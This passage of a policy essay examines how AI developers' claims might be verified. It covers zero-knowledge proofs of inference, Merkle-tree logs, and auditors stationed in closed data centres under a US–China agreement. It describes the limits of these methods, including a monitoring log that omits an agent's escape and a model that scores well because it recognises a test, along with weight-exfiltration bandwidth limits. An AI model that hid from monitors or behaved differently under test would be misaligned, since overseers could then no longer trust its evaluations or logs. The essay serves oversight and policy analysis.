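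zkLLM, an earlier system, was slower. It needed about 15 minutes to prove one answer from a model with up to 13 billion parameters, according to Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*. *NanoZK* (2026) splits the work so that many computers can prove different layers of a model at once. Its proofs take about 6.9 kilobytes per layer, but that figure is for models whose layers are at most 768 numbers wide, which is tiny by current standards. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) reports that its system can handle DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as the largest model in Liang and colleagues' benchmarks.

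If proving time rose in proportion to size, the method would need almost two hours for one short text at that scale. A developer could wait that long for a few important claims, but an agent working on a long task may produce hundreds of times as much text, and an audit may cover thousands of tasks.

Proving how a developer trained a model is much harder. Liang and colleagues cite a method that takes about 15 minutes to prove each training step of a fairly small image model. At that rate, 10,000 steps would take more than 100 days. Liang and colleagues therefore prove only what the finished model does, so their own method cannot show that training never rewarded deception.

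Anchuri and colleagues offer a way to check that a company used the model it claims, which takes less computation. The company commits to every intermediate number in the calculation with a Merkle tree. The verifier picks a random path from the output back to the input and checks the numbers along it against the committed weights. Checking isolated numbers worked badly because a substitute model often differed noticeably only in the later layers. The path method cut proving time from minutes to milliseconds and detected the substitutions and forgeries the researchers tried, in tests that included a 7-billion-parameter model.

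This method could detect a company that showed auditors a safe model and gave customers a different one, much as Volkswagen's cars behaved differently in the laboratory than on the road. But its reliability rests on experiments, without the near certainty of a full proof, and someone may invent a better forgery. It also reveals some of the model's internal numbers, so a developer would have to weigh the method's speed against the loss of secrecy.

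### What the proofs leave out

All these methods can show that a record or a model has not changed since the developer committed to it, but not that the record was complete or true at the time. If OpenAI's monitoring misses an escape, the log will omit it, and the Merkle tree will show only that the incomplete log has not been altered. If an engineer records a break-in as a routine fault, a zero-knowledge proof can correctly show that the log contains no break-ins. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, the proof will still confirm its good score.

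Chemical inspectors have the same problem with declarations. SNHR, a Syrian human rights group, reports that in June 2026 Syria's new authorities amended the Assad government's declaration to the OPCW, adding sites, materials and munitions that it had left out. The OPCW's staff had said years earlier that the declaration was neither accurate nor complete. A hash would have proved only that the declaration had not changed since Syria submitted it.

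People and institutions have to supply what is missing.

| Method | What it can show | What others must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Managed access | That a hidden item probably has no forbidden use | An inspectorate the host doesn't control, and someone willing to request an inspection |
| Hash or Merkle tree | That nobody changed an entry after a certain date | A public register for the roots, and people who can reveal missing entries |
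| Secure hardware | That an agreed test gave this score on these weights | Independent checks of the chips, and an auditor who designs a good test |
| Zero-knowledge proof | That the committed model achieved this result | An auditor who chooses the test, and an inspector who confirms that the company uses that model |

Employees are often the only people who know that an entry is missing, so the log's value depends on whether they can safely report it. Outside organisations can help too. Hugging Face, for example, recovered its own records of the July attack, and an investigator could compare them with OpenAI's log. A regulator with legal inspection powers is best placed to collect both sets of records. Legislators have to define what counts as an incident, or a company could seal an accurate log that excluded most of what outsiders want to know.

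An embedded auditor can check whether entries are true when staff make them, for example by triggering a harmless fault and seeing whether it appears in the log. Repeating this 100 times would give a rough estimate of how much the company's monitoring misses. The estimate might be too optimistic because an agent trying to hide would be harder to notice than a planted fault, but the public would still learn more from it about the log's completeness than from any proof.

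### Auditors inside closed data centres

*AI 2040*, a scenario published in 2026 with a set of policy proposals, includes a plan for combining human inspectors with technical controls. The plan assumes that the United States and China have agreed to limit AI development and that neither trusts the other. Each would need to see how the other uses its computing power, while keeping model weights safe from theft. The plan compares four arrangements.

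The writers prefer the most open option, total research transparency. Developers would publish nearly all their algorithms, code and experiments, and anyone could buy computing time inside the research data centres to study unfinished models. The weights, some training data and a few other items would stay in a database that no human could read directly. To keep the weights from leaking, each data centre would limit its outgoing data to about one megabyte per second, and a public record would keep a copy of everything sent. At that rate, copying out a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, stored at one byte per parameter, would take nearly eight days even if nothing else was sent. The limit would slow a thief, but someone would still have to notice weights hidden among ordinary files.

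Under filtered transparency, researchers and computers would be inside a guarded boundary with American and Chinese auditors. The auditors would write reports for the outside world, with redactions agreed by both governments. Finished models could leave the boundary for other data centres that serve customers, and the researchers could go home. The public would have to trust the auditors' judgement and both governments' redactions. Although the two governments are rivals, they might agree to hide a danger that embarrassed them both.

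The third arrangement, algorithmic security, would station auditors and researchers in closed data centres and forbid them to leave or send information out. Secure hardware protects secrets in a similar way, but it can at least output a score. If the auditors could not communicate, they could discover a serious danger and be unable to warn anyone, and outsiders could not tell whether the auditors had become too friendly with the researchers they lived among. Letting the auditors send a fixed set of signals, such as "continue", "pause" and "access refused", would make the arrangement much safer and reveal very little about an algorithm. Outsiders would still have to trust that the auditors had good reasons for each signal.

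The fourth is to ban AI research that needs large amounts of computing power. Inspectors would check declared computers and look for hidden ones, without needing access to algorithms. This requires the least trust in auditors to keep secrets, but it gives up whatever benefits the research would bring.

The writers guess that about 67% of new algorithmic ideas would leak under total research transparency, 47% under filtered transparency and 14% in closed data centres. They call these estimates very rough and say they are not security experts. They accept the extra leaks because they fear bad regulation more than secret projects, and because they think many outside experts would catch mistakes that a few overworked auditors missed. They concede that companies required to publish everything might avoid research likely to produce embarrassing results.

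Filtered transparency seems a better starting point for developers now than full openness, because it resembles the embedded evaluations they have already accepted and does not require them to publish their most valuable ideas. The case for full openness depends on an agreement that limits how fast anyone can use those ideas. Without one, publication could immediately help rivals and secret projects.

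Even auditors who live in a data centre can see only what happens there. A government that wanted to cheat could run its secret project somewhere else, perhaps using published algorithms. The agreement would therefore also need something like challenge inspections, which give inspectors the right to visit undeclared sites at short notice, and governments willing to use them.
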